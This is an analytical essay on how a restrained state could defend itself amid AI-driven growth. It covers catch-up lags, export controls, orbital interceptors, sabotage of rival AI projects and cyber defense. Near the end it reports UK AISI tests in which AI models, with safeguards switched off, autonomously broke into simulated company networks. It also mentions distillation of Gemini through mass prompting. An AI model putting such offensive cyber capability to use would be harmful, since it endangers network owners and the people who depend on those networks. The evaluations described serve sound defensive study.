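Imitation also means that g in the formula should be the difference between the two actors' growth rates, which a restrained actor can make small without claiming anything new. Suppose the rival grows at 3% a year, with two points from better technology and one from new land and people. If the restrained actor copies the technology, it grows at 2% on its existing land, and the gap widens by only 1% a year, which gives the 230 years in the last row of the table.

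But a country can acquire a technology without using it widely. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) cites a study by Comin and Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones, and technologies in general have been arriving sooner. Yet the gap in how intensively countries use them has grown. An army with one modern drone has access to the technology but still lacks the factories, trained operators and spare parts it needs to defend a border.

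### Outgrowing the world without fighting it

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson describes how a leading country might peacefully pull away from all the others. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce still more output. Growth might then become faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

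In the simplest version of the model, countries neither trade nor copy each other, and a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

Y₀ is the starting output and c is a constant, the same for every country. The larger country grows faster because it is larger. Suppose one country starts with twice the output of another and grows at 6% a year at first, while the smaller one grows at 3%. The larger country has 3.5 times the smaller one's output after 10 years, 11 times after 15 years and 26 times after 16. Soon afterward the equation gives an infinite output, so it must stop applying before then. While it does apply, stronger defenses add very little time. If both countries spend the same share of their output on their forces, the smaller one holds for just under 15 years with a k of 10, and for only 16.5 years with a k of 100. The smaller country falls behind in this example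 because it started out smaller, not because it chose restraint.

The result changes once countries trade, because trading partners grow more as a single economy would. To outgrow a bloc of all other countries, a country would then need more than half of world output, and the United States now has a quarter. Davidson thinks leading in AI might get it there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar change would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

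No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Chip production alone depends on specialized steps in several countries. But a country that expected its economy to double every year might accept a sharp temporary loss in return for permanent dominance, or withdraw from trade gradually.

Another objection is that the winners might turn on each other. If 51 out of 100 equals can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can next outgrow the other 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first group. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of it from breaking away.

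Davidson finds imitation the hardest objection to answer. American companies with the best AI would want to sell it to German manufacturers, who have the factories and skilled workers. German factories would then make many of the new robots, and those robots would build the next generation. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that its own companies badly want to make. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

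The model depends on an acceleration that most economists do not expect. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a public bet on whether American output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The side betting on fast growth put up $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance is 20%. A restrained actor has reason to take fast growth seriously even if it doesn't think it likely, because fast growth would greatly shorten the time it could hold what it has.

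### How far followers lag today

AI offers some of the best current measurements of how closely imitators follow a leader. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which their developers do not release for download. For each day since January, it found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. A separate Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

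The true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models unreleased. The lag varies by subject as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, puts it at about seven months for spatial reasoning and six to seven for cyber capabilities.

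These figures are also backward-looking, since they show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need much longer to reach the leader's present position, for example if the leader's best models are already speeding up its research. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 considers this distinction important. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, finds that the gap moves in cycles, opening when a leading company makes an advance and closing as others work out how it was done. Someone who measured the gap late in a cycle would be too optimistic about the follower's ability to keep up.

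Still, followers have stayed close with far fewer resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers can find new methods themselves, copy the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models, which is known as distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Distillation probably lets a follower reach similar abilities with several times less computing. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that these methods are not enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage, because leaders also have talented researchers and can copy their followers.

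For a restrained actor, a lag of a few months is encouraging, but it is not military parity. Downloading an open model gives a country the model's abilities, but not the chips to run as many copies as its rival or the factories to build what the model designs. Armies also take years to buy equipment and change their training. The companies in these comparisons have been buying more computing power every year, and nobody has shown that a follower with a fixed stock of chips could stay four months behind.

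### Secrecy and export controls

Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) uses both cases to argue that secrecy could be much more effective during very fast progress, because research might speed up ten or a hundred times while human spies worked at their usual pace. A single company also has fewer leaks than a whole economy, and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years.

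His model shows that a leader can stay ahead without making more discoveries than everyone else combined. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while nine competitors make 10 each and publish half. Each competitor can use 50 new discoveries a year, its own 10 plus 5 from each of the other eight. The leader can use 57, its own 12 plus the 45 that the others published. It gains ground on every competitor while making less than an eighth of the discoveries.

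After criticism, Kokotajlo added a note that he intended to improve the argument significantly, and part of it is open to question. If followers have capable AI of their own, they can use it to reverse-engineer the leader's products, so copying should speed up as well. The argument is much stronger when the restrained actor has declined to develop AI or cannot get access to it. Total secrecy is also expensive, because a company that sells nothing depends on money from investors or its government.

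Export controls restrict physical goods such as chips, which are harder to copy than ideas. Epoch AI expects the controls to keep the gap between American and Chinese AI from narrowing much over the next two or three years, although Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and may eventually make enough of their own. Leading companies could also stop distillation by reserving their best models for selected customers, but so far they have had trouble policing it. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works.

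A restrained actor that keeps up by copying the leader therefore depends on the leader's willingness to publish and sell. That willingness may not last, since the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) states that the American government aims to keep its lead in AI. The actor needs enough scientists and engineers of its own to continue if it loses access.

### Ways to keep up while restrained

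Spending a high share of a fixed economy on research gives the actor the most independence. The actor cannot match a growing rival in every field for long, but it only has to stay competitive in the fields that affect k. A state that doesn't plan to conquer anyone can skip long-range bombers and concentrate on sensors, mines and interceptors. It still has to study new ways of attacking so that it knows what to defend against.

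The actor can also grow by using its land, energy and workers more efficiently. This keeps g down, as in the example of copied technology, but it narrows an existing gap only if the rival doesn't adopt the same improvements. Epoch AI makes the same point about computing, where a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides benefit equally from an improvement. Efficiency also has physical limits on a fixed territory, so a rival that keeps adding territory will eventually grow faster.

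Restrained states can make up for being small by forming alliances. If the nine competitors in the earlier example shared all their discoveries with each other and none with the leader, each could use 90 discoveries a year and the leader only 12. In Davidson's model, no rival could outgrow a group of restrained states with more than half of world output as long as the group stayed together. Kokotajlo doubts that AI research is easy to pool, because he thinks it depends on a few unusual people talking face to face. Allies may also lose interest in restraint, or leave once they are strong enough to do without the rest.

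Trade and licensing are cheaper than inventing everything, and they can give a small country some leverage. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, by William MacAskill, notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. New chip plants are slow to build, so these countries would have substantial bargaining power early in a period of rapid AI progress. They could trade chips and equipment for access to the best AI. Their leverage would shrink as the leader built its own plants. They would therefore have to use it early, and in exchange for something the leader could not easily take back.

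Limits that bind everyone are the only method on this list that slows the rival down. Cutting a rival's growth from 30% to 3% a year would extend the holding time tenfold, which no plausible improvement in k could do. MacAskill suggests international limits on how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year, and agreements not to seize unclaimed resources in space for the time being. Chip plants and power stations are visible, so each side could check for cheating and stop complying if it found any. He thinks American and Chinese leaders might both want this, because an economy that doubled every six months could remove them from power. The leading country might also promise to share the benefits of AI and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries felt less need to race.

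But a restrained actor can't bring about such an agreement alone, and a small one may have little influence on the terms. A rival with locust-like values would not sign. Software progress is also much harder to verify than construction. A restrained actor should probably pursue an agreement while also funding its own research and joining an alliance, since the research and the alliance would still be useful if the talks failed.

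### The years before technological maturity

At technological maturity, when people have found nearly all possible technologies, followers would learn whatever the leader knew, and k would stop changing. A restrained actor could then work out what it needed to defend itself and rely on the answer.

The years before maturity are more dangerous because fast growth can turn a short lag into a very large gap. Coefficient Giving compares this to cyclists thirty seconds apart. When the leader reaches a downhill stretch, the same thirty seconds becomes a much greater distance. If a follower is D years behind a leader growing at rate g, the leader is e^(gD) times as large. With a five-year lag, the leader is 1.2 times as large at 3% growth, 4.5 times at 30% and 20 times at 60%. Once growth stops, the follower catches up within five years. An actor with a k of 10 and a steady five-year lag would be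 secure before and after the fast period but might not survive it. Its longest safe lag is ln(k)/g, the same as its holding time.

A lag also affects the quality of weapons. Kokotajlo argues that the strongest powers of the industrial era could sometimes have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier, and cites fleets from 1850 that were obsolete by 1860. If progress were a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of under four months, which is about how far open AI models now trail closed ones, would be equivalent to those 30 years. The comparison is speculative, and winning a sea battle is easier than occupying a defended country. But it suggests that if progress sped up, a lag that is harmless today could become fatal without getting any longer.

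A leader in this period that expects others to catch up at maturity also has a reason to act quickly, because its best chance to conquer them is while it is still ahead. Davidson describes a peaceful way for it to make the lead permanent. A country that produced 90% of world output because of better technology would lose that position once technology stopped improving and others caught up. If it claimed the resources of the solar system first, its advantage would no longer depend on technology. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. An actor with only its share of the sunlight on Earth would need a k of more than a billion to defend itself against a rival that controlled the rest and could use it all for war.

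## Defenses that reach beyond one's own borders

Some defenses work only from outside the territory they protect, so an actor that stays strictly within its borders may be unable to defend them. Sensors abroad can give earlier warning. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and a radar on the defender's own soil cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon. The United States has therefore kept a missile-warning radar in Greenland since the early 1960s. Disease surveillance abroad, or warning posts between stars, would also gain time. A defender may also have to intercept a weapon early, before it splits into many smaller targets. And some threats have to be stopped at their source, because nothing can stop them once they are ready.

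An actor can have all of these reasons without wanting anyone's land. Its neighbors may still see its defenses beyond its borders as preparation to attack, which is the security dilemma again.

### Shooting down missiles from orbit

A long-range missile is easiest to destroy while its engines are burning, when it is bright, hot and in one piece. Afterward it releases its warheads, often with decoys. The engines burn for only a few minutes, usually over the attacker's territory, and interceptors based in the defender's country are too far away to arrive in time. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would therefore put interceptors on satellites.

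These satellites cannot hover over a launch site. They circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, so nearly all of them are out of range at any moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, estimate how many a shield would need, using a method that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. In outline, the calculation is

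r = v(T − t) + a

N = M × z × 4R² / r²

Here r is the maximum distance from which an interceptor can reach the missile in time, v is the interceptor's speed, T is how long the missile's engines burn, t is the time needed to detect the launch and decide to fire, and a is the radius of the launch area. N is the number of interceptors in orbit, M is the number of missiles launched together, R is the Earth's radius, and z is the share of the Earth's surface the satellites must cover.

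Suppose North Korea launches four missiles from one base, each with a 100-second burn. If the defender takes 30 seconds to fire and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometers a second, it can cover 280 kilometers in the remaining 70 seconds. The satellites have to cover everything between about 43° north and 43° south, which is 68% of the Earth's surface. For each interceptor in range, about 1,400 have to be in orbit, so four missiles require about 5,600. Stein and colleagues put the figure at over 5,000. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives:

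| Case | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 5,600 |
| The defender takes 45 seconds to fire | 9,100 |
| The interceptor flies at 6 kilometers a second | 2,500 |
| The defender wants two interceptors for each missile | 11,300 |
| The missiles burn for 190 seconds | 1,100 |
| The missiles burn for 289 seconds | 400 |

North Korea may not be able to build a missile with a 100-second burn. American officials said the Hwasong-15 burned for 289 seconds in a test, and a shield against four of those looks much more practical. But the attacker chooses the burn time, and the physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a 100-second missile would be only about 5% heavier than a slower one. The shield would have to be 14 times larger to stop it. Against missiles with a 190-second burn from China's densest silo field, which has 110 silos, the same formula gives about 27,000 interceptors. That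 is more than twice the number of satellites in Starlink, the largest satellite network in existence, which has about 10,500.

Countering an added missile costs the defender far more than the missile costs the attacker. Each missile the attacker adds at the same base requires another 1,400 interceptors. At $1.3 million each, a price Stein and colleagues chose to favor the defender, those would cost $1.8 billion before launch costs. About a fifth of the satellites would also need replacing every year because they don't last long in such low orbits. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a national shield of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the shield's 7,800 orbital interceptors could engage only ten missiles at once.

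An attacker could also shoot at the interceptors. A 1990 study by an American weapons laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons had a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended interceptors, although the anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than those weapons. An attacker might only need to destroy the few interceptors overhead just before a launch.

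A faster response would reduce the number of satellites needed, but with only 15 seconds to fire, nobody would have time to decide whether to do so. The system might attack a peaceful space launch. Even a successful interception can leave the warhead intact, and the warhead may then fall on a country not involved in the war.

The US Space Force thinks the system is feasible. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that 12 companies have received $3.2 billion to build prototypes, with flight tests planned from 2027 and an attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029. In November 2026 the program's deputy director told DefenseScoop that work was continuing on money already committed (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*). A successful test would show that an interceptor can hit a missile, but it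 would not solve the cost problem. Orbital interceptors might protect a very rich state from a poor one with a few slow missiles, but a restrained actor facing a larger rival is usually in the opposite position.

### Whether orbit favors attack

Many strategists believe that attack has the advantage in orbit, because satellites follow predictable paths, carry little protection and cost more than the weapons that destroy them. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, agrees about single satellites, but rates the balance as roughly neutral for a whole constellation, depending on its size, and slightly favorable to defense for a country's overall ability to use space. If a satellite fails, its users can move their signals to another, and an attacker then has to find the signals again among thousands of satellites, some of which belong to neutral countries.

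Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) that the trend favors attack. A new GPS satellite costs about $497 million, while experimenters jammed a drone's GPS reception at close range with a $420 radio. Cheaper launches let a country put weapons into orbit faster, refueling would let them maneuver more, and better tracking makes satellites harder to hide.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Goodman uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, not that it is easier than defense. The price comparisons also share the flaw of early comparisons between missiles and tanks after 1973. A cheap jammer affects one area for a while and leaves the GPS satellites working everywhere else. Townsend's case is more convincing for communications and photography, where many satellites can do the same job.

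A restrained actor can rely on satellites for information more confidently than it can rely on space-based interceptors for defense. A message can wait a minute for another satellite or take a different route, but an interceptor that arrives a minute late is useless.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) concludes that a defender in space has to counterattack immediately because it cannot hide or fortify its position. If that is right, even an actor with no ambitions in space would need weapons there that look like an aggressor's. Townsend's alternative is to spread the work over many satellites, which adds safety without threatening anyone.

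### Buffer zones, foreign networks and asteroids

States have often tried to gain warning time by controlling land beyond their borders. Townsend notes that a state that wants only security may seize territory as a buffer and so look greedy. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded Finnish land because the border ran about 20 miles from Leningrad, and offered a larger area farther north in return. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union took the land in the war that followed. The seizure helped turn Finland from a neutral neighbor into an enemy, and in June 1941 Finland joined Germany's attack to get the land back.

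A forward base can provide warning without conquest if the host agrees to it. But the host can change its mind, so a state that depends on such a base has to plan for losing it. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991, and the United States left its naval base at Subic Bay the following year.

In its 2018 cyber strategy, the US Department of Defense adopted a policy called "defend forward," which directed American forces to disrupt hostile computer operations at their source, including operations that fall short of armed conflict. A defender who waits at home gets little warning, since an attack can cross the world in under a second and the attacker may have spent months preparing it. Some allies invite American teams to search their networks for intruders, but other operations take place without the network owner's consent. During the November 2018 elections,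 according to press reports, American operators cut off the internet access of a Russian company known for online propaganda. Access that lets a defender watch an attacker's network often lets it damage the network too, so an owner who discovers the intrusion has to guess its purpose.

Asteroid deflection also works best far from Earth. Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second ten years before an impact would move it about 3,000 kilometers if the drift simply added up, and usually more because the push also changes its orbit. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time each orbit takes by about half an hour.

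The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that the ability to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to direct one toward it. Asteroids pass near Earth far more often than they hit it, so someone with this ability would have more chances to turn an asteroid into a weapon than to prevent a natural impact. But an asteroid is a poor weapon for most purposes, because it would take years to arrive, other countries could see it coming, and those with the same technology could push it away again. The danger is greatest if only one actor has the technology.

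### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend defense at the source to AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that the only state with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate those rivals. To prevent this, they argue, the rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and, if that failed, moving on to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

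Under MAIM, a state's security depends on knowing what happens inside foreign laboratories and being able to stop it. Strong borders and a well-protected nuclear arsenal may not be enough if a rival's AI could find a way around both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them. The United States and China might meet that condition, but a small restrained state probably would not. It would depend on one great power to restrain the other, and on both not to dominate it afterward.

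States under MAIM also have to leave their own AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if both sides protected their data centers well enough against hackers, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that securing everything would take time a racing state could not spare. These obstacles may keep AI projects vulnerable for several years, but not necessarily longer.

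Detection may be harder than sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised American officials when it was released in January 2025. A state could also mistake a rival's ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it. Each side might then strike early because it expects the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these fears with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed limits would reduce them. They are right about the fears, but inspections need the rival's consent, and the case for MAIM is strongest when the rival won't give it.

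Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, and David Abecassis, also object that sabotage may hurt the rival too little to deter it. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Under the earlier rule for attackers, if dominance is worth 1,000, the project costs 20, and failure carries no further penalty, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the rival sees more than a 2% chance of escaping sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't deter, because it delays the project and forces the rival to spend money on protection. Delay helps a state that is trying to catch up, but it provides much less security than successful deterrence would.

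Hendrycks and Khoja propose that fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, should trigger an attack. A rival could approach that point gradually, handing over a little more of the research each month, much as Schelling's child wades into the water. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some ambiguity can discourage a rival, and that continuing talks can clarify where the limit lies. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is more pessimistic about the whole scheme.

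Even if sabotage works, a state could use it for something other than defense. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defense against a bid for total power. A state that is already ahead could also claim self-defense while disabling every competitor and continuing its own work. The claim is much more believable from a state that accepts the limits it enforces on others.

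### Telling an outpost from expansion

A neighbor trying to judge a defensive outpost can ask whether it could seize anything, whether outsiders can inspect it, and whether its owner could share it or withdraw it. The cases differ a good deal:

| Outpost | Could it seize anything? | Can others inspect it? | Could the owner share or withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning radar abroad | No | Mostly | Can share the data, and the host can close the site |
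| Interceptors in orbit | No land, but they could destroy satellites | The hardware, perhaps, but hardly the software | Would lapse within years without replacements |
| Buffer zone | The owner has already taken land | Yes | Can withdraw, but often doesn't |
| Access to a rival's network | Data, and sometimes control of machines | No, because disclosure usually ends the access | Can withdraw, but nobody can confirm it |
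| Asteroid deflector | No, but it could direct an impact | Yes, during years of flight | Several countries could control it jointly |
| Means of sabotaging AI | Possibly the AI itself | Very little | Shared off-switches could replace it |

Asking whether an outpost seizes anything can give false reassurance, because an outpost that seizes nothing may still help its owner take something. A radar can guide an attack, and a shield can make its owner more willing to start a war. Interceptors could also keep everyone else out of orbit, which amounts to claiming it. A better question is what the owner could do with the outpost that it could not do before.

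Inspectors can identify equipment more reliably than they can determine how its owner plans to use it. China's SJ-21 satellite has towed a dead Chinese satellite out of the way, and it could use the same grip to disable a working American one. Goodman notes that a satellite can carry an unknown payload even when everybody knows its position. A rival may also learn from a detailed inspection how to defeat the defense, so a restrained actor has a legitimate reason to refuse such an inspection.

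A country can easily offer to share its defenses, but other countries find such offers hard to believe. When Ronald Reagan told Mikhail Gorbachev in 1986 that the United States would share its planned missile shield, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. An offer is more convincing if other countries help build and run the system from the beginning, although any partner could then block its use in an emergency.

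Promises to withdraw from captured land often fail once people have reasons to stay. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and valued them partly because Syrian guns had shelled Israeli villages from that high ground. Israeli civilians soon settled there, and in 1981 Israel extended its law to the area. An actor that wants a buffer only for defense should keep its civilians out, since moving them later is much harder.

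## Defending computer networks

Many strategists assume that attack has the advantage in computer networks. If they are right, an intruder could disable a restrained actor's electricity, banks and border radars from abroad. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, objected that people who believed this had neither clearly defined the advantage nor measured it.

### Slayton's estimate

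Slayton argued that computer networks have no single offense-defense balance. The balance can be estimated only between two particular adversaries, because the outcome depends on their skills and the technology each uses. An intruder who fails to break into a well-run bank may succeed at a badly run hospital that uses the same software.

Her measure also differs from the cost ratio, k. For each side, she subtracts the cost of an operation from its value to that side. Suppose an attacker spends 50 on sabotage that the defender could have prevented for 10. Defense has a fivefold advantage by cost alone. But if the sabotage is worth 200 to the attacker and the defender never spent the 10, the attacker gains a net 150.

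Slayton tested her approach on Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and was discovered in 2010. Most observers attribute it to the United States and Israel. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective, although many observers took it as proof that attack had the advantage. Sabotaging machinery is often more expensive than preventing the sabotage because the attacker has to understand the machines as well as the computers. She thinks attackers seem to have the advantage mainly because their goals are usually simple and defenders manage their systems poorly.

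One case is not enough to establish a rule, and outsiders can only guess what a secret operation cost. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2025 review of the arguments, found that scholars still tended to think offense had the advantage, though they had not reached a consensus. But Slayton's emphasis on skill matters more now than in 2017, because AI can supply skill to attackers or defenders who lack it.

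### The race to repair a flaw

Intruders often rely on flaws, mistakes in a program that let an outsider do something its owner never intended. The defender has to find the flaw, write a fix and install it on every machine that runs the program, while the attacker has to find the flaw and work out how to use it.

Suppose an attacker and a defender both begin searching for the same flaw on day 0. The defender takes 200 days to find it, 20 to write a repair and 30 to install the repair, so it finishes on day 250. The attacker takes 230 days to find the flaw and 40 to prepare an attack, so it is ready on day 270, 20 days too late.

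Now suppose AI makes both sides ten times faster at everything except installation. Installation still takes 30 days, because staff have to test the repair and wait for a chance to shut down the machines. The defender has written its repair by day 22 and the attacker is ready on day 27, but the defender doesn't finish installing the repair until day 52.

| Case | Repair installed | Attack ready | Result |
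|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | Day 250 | Day 270 | Safe |
| AI makes both sides ten times faster, except at installation | Day 52 | Day 27 | Exposed for 25 days |
| The same, but installation takes one day | Day 23 | Day 27 | Safe |
| Installation takes 30 days, but the defender starts using AI 30 days before the attacker | Day 22 | Day 27 | Safe |
| The defender gets the AI 120 days after the attacker | Day 160 | Day 27 | Exposed for 133 days |
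| Only the attacker has AI | Day 250 | Day 27 | Exposed for 223 days |

More generally, suppose the defender would finish writing its repair L days before the attacker was ready. If AI makes both sides s times faster, that lead shrinks to L/s days. The defender must still install the repair, which AI does not speed up, so the network stays safe only if L/s is longer than the installation time. Here L is 50 days and installation takes 30, so the attacker will be ready before the repair is installed if AI makes both sides more than about 1.7 times faster.

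A defender that installs every software repair within a day will sometimes crash its own systems. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world.

The table covers a single flaw, but a defender may have to deal with thousands at once. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks this is the most underrated danger. In The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*, he warns that AI may reveal more flaws than anyone can sort through and repair. If AI finds 1,000 flaws in a country's systems and its engineers can repair 50 a week, the last flaw will remain unrepaired for 20 weeks.

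### Why defenders may gain in the long run

A developer can search a program for flaws before releasing it. In the example, the developer could remove the flaw by searching and repairing with AI for 22 days before release, and users would have no patch to install. Attackers cannot search an unreleased private program, but they can search open-source software because its code is public. New Zealand's NCSC expects people to use AI extensively to search open-source code.

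Flaws may also run out. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, a defender that finds all ten flaws leaves the attacker none to exploit. In practice, programmers keep adding flaws, so the number present at any time is roughly the number added each year multiplied by how many years each survives. If programmers add 100 flaws a year and each survives for six months, a system has about 50. AI that finds flaws ten times faster could reduce this to five. But if AI also helps programmers write ten times as much code, with the same number of flaws per line, the system would again have about 50.

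Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of software flaws. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Although seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code, the project took roughly 20 person-years. AI may greatly reduce the work such proofs require. A proof does not catch mistakes in the specification, however, and it does not protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

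A small actor's ability to defend its networks depends heavily on whether the flaws in its software eventually run out. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's argument that defenders must now spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If that held forever, the richer side would win, and a restrained actor would eventually lose to a rival that kept growing. Breunig's evidence is that AI models got further in simulated attacks when they used more computing power. But the simulated networks had known weaknesses that nobody was repairing, so the results don't show that a thoroughly searched program keeps yielding new flaws.

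Defenders can also share the expense of finding flaws. One repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including small countries that didn't help find the flaw. But for programs that only it uses, such as those running its power stations or border defenses, a restrained actor has to pay for the search itself or let an ally see the code.

### Why the transition may favor attackers

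Most organizations must defend equipment they have neglected for decades. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, energy companies and other critical industries still run many systems that were never designed to connect to the internet. Some are hard to repair or cannot run modern security software. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne blames organizations for "doing tech on the cheap" and says AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far greater scale.

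The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant. In large organizations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways. This supports Slayton's point about poor management and means defenders could prevent many attacks with methods they already know. It also means the defenders who need AI most may be the least able to use it well.

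Whitehouse expects a "rocky and uneven" transition that leaves Britain in a much better position. An earlier NCSC assessment similarly predicted a divide between systems that keep pace with AI and a large number that do not. A restrained actor whose systems do not keep pace cannot count on surviving long enough to benefit.

### What tests found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks, which it calls ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial systems.

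AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a test network called The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version succeeded twice as often and also completed another network, Cooling Tower. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access.

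AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Defenses operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
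| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December report | Zero Energy | None | Automated protection, no response team |
| GPT-6 Astra, December report | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | Automated protection, no response team |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December report | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Automated protection, no response team |

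GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The $168 leaves out the cost of developing the model, getting into the network and avoiding the people who would normally be watching it, so it isn't directly comparable to five months of skilled work on the defense.

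Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features. The network was small and had no real users. A setup error also let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. The NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. It does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

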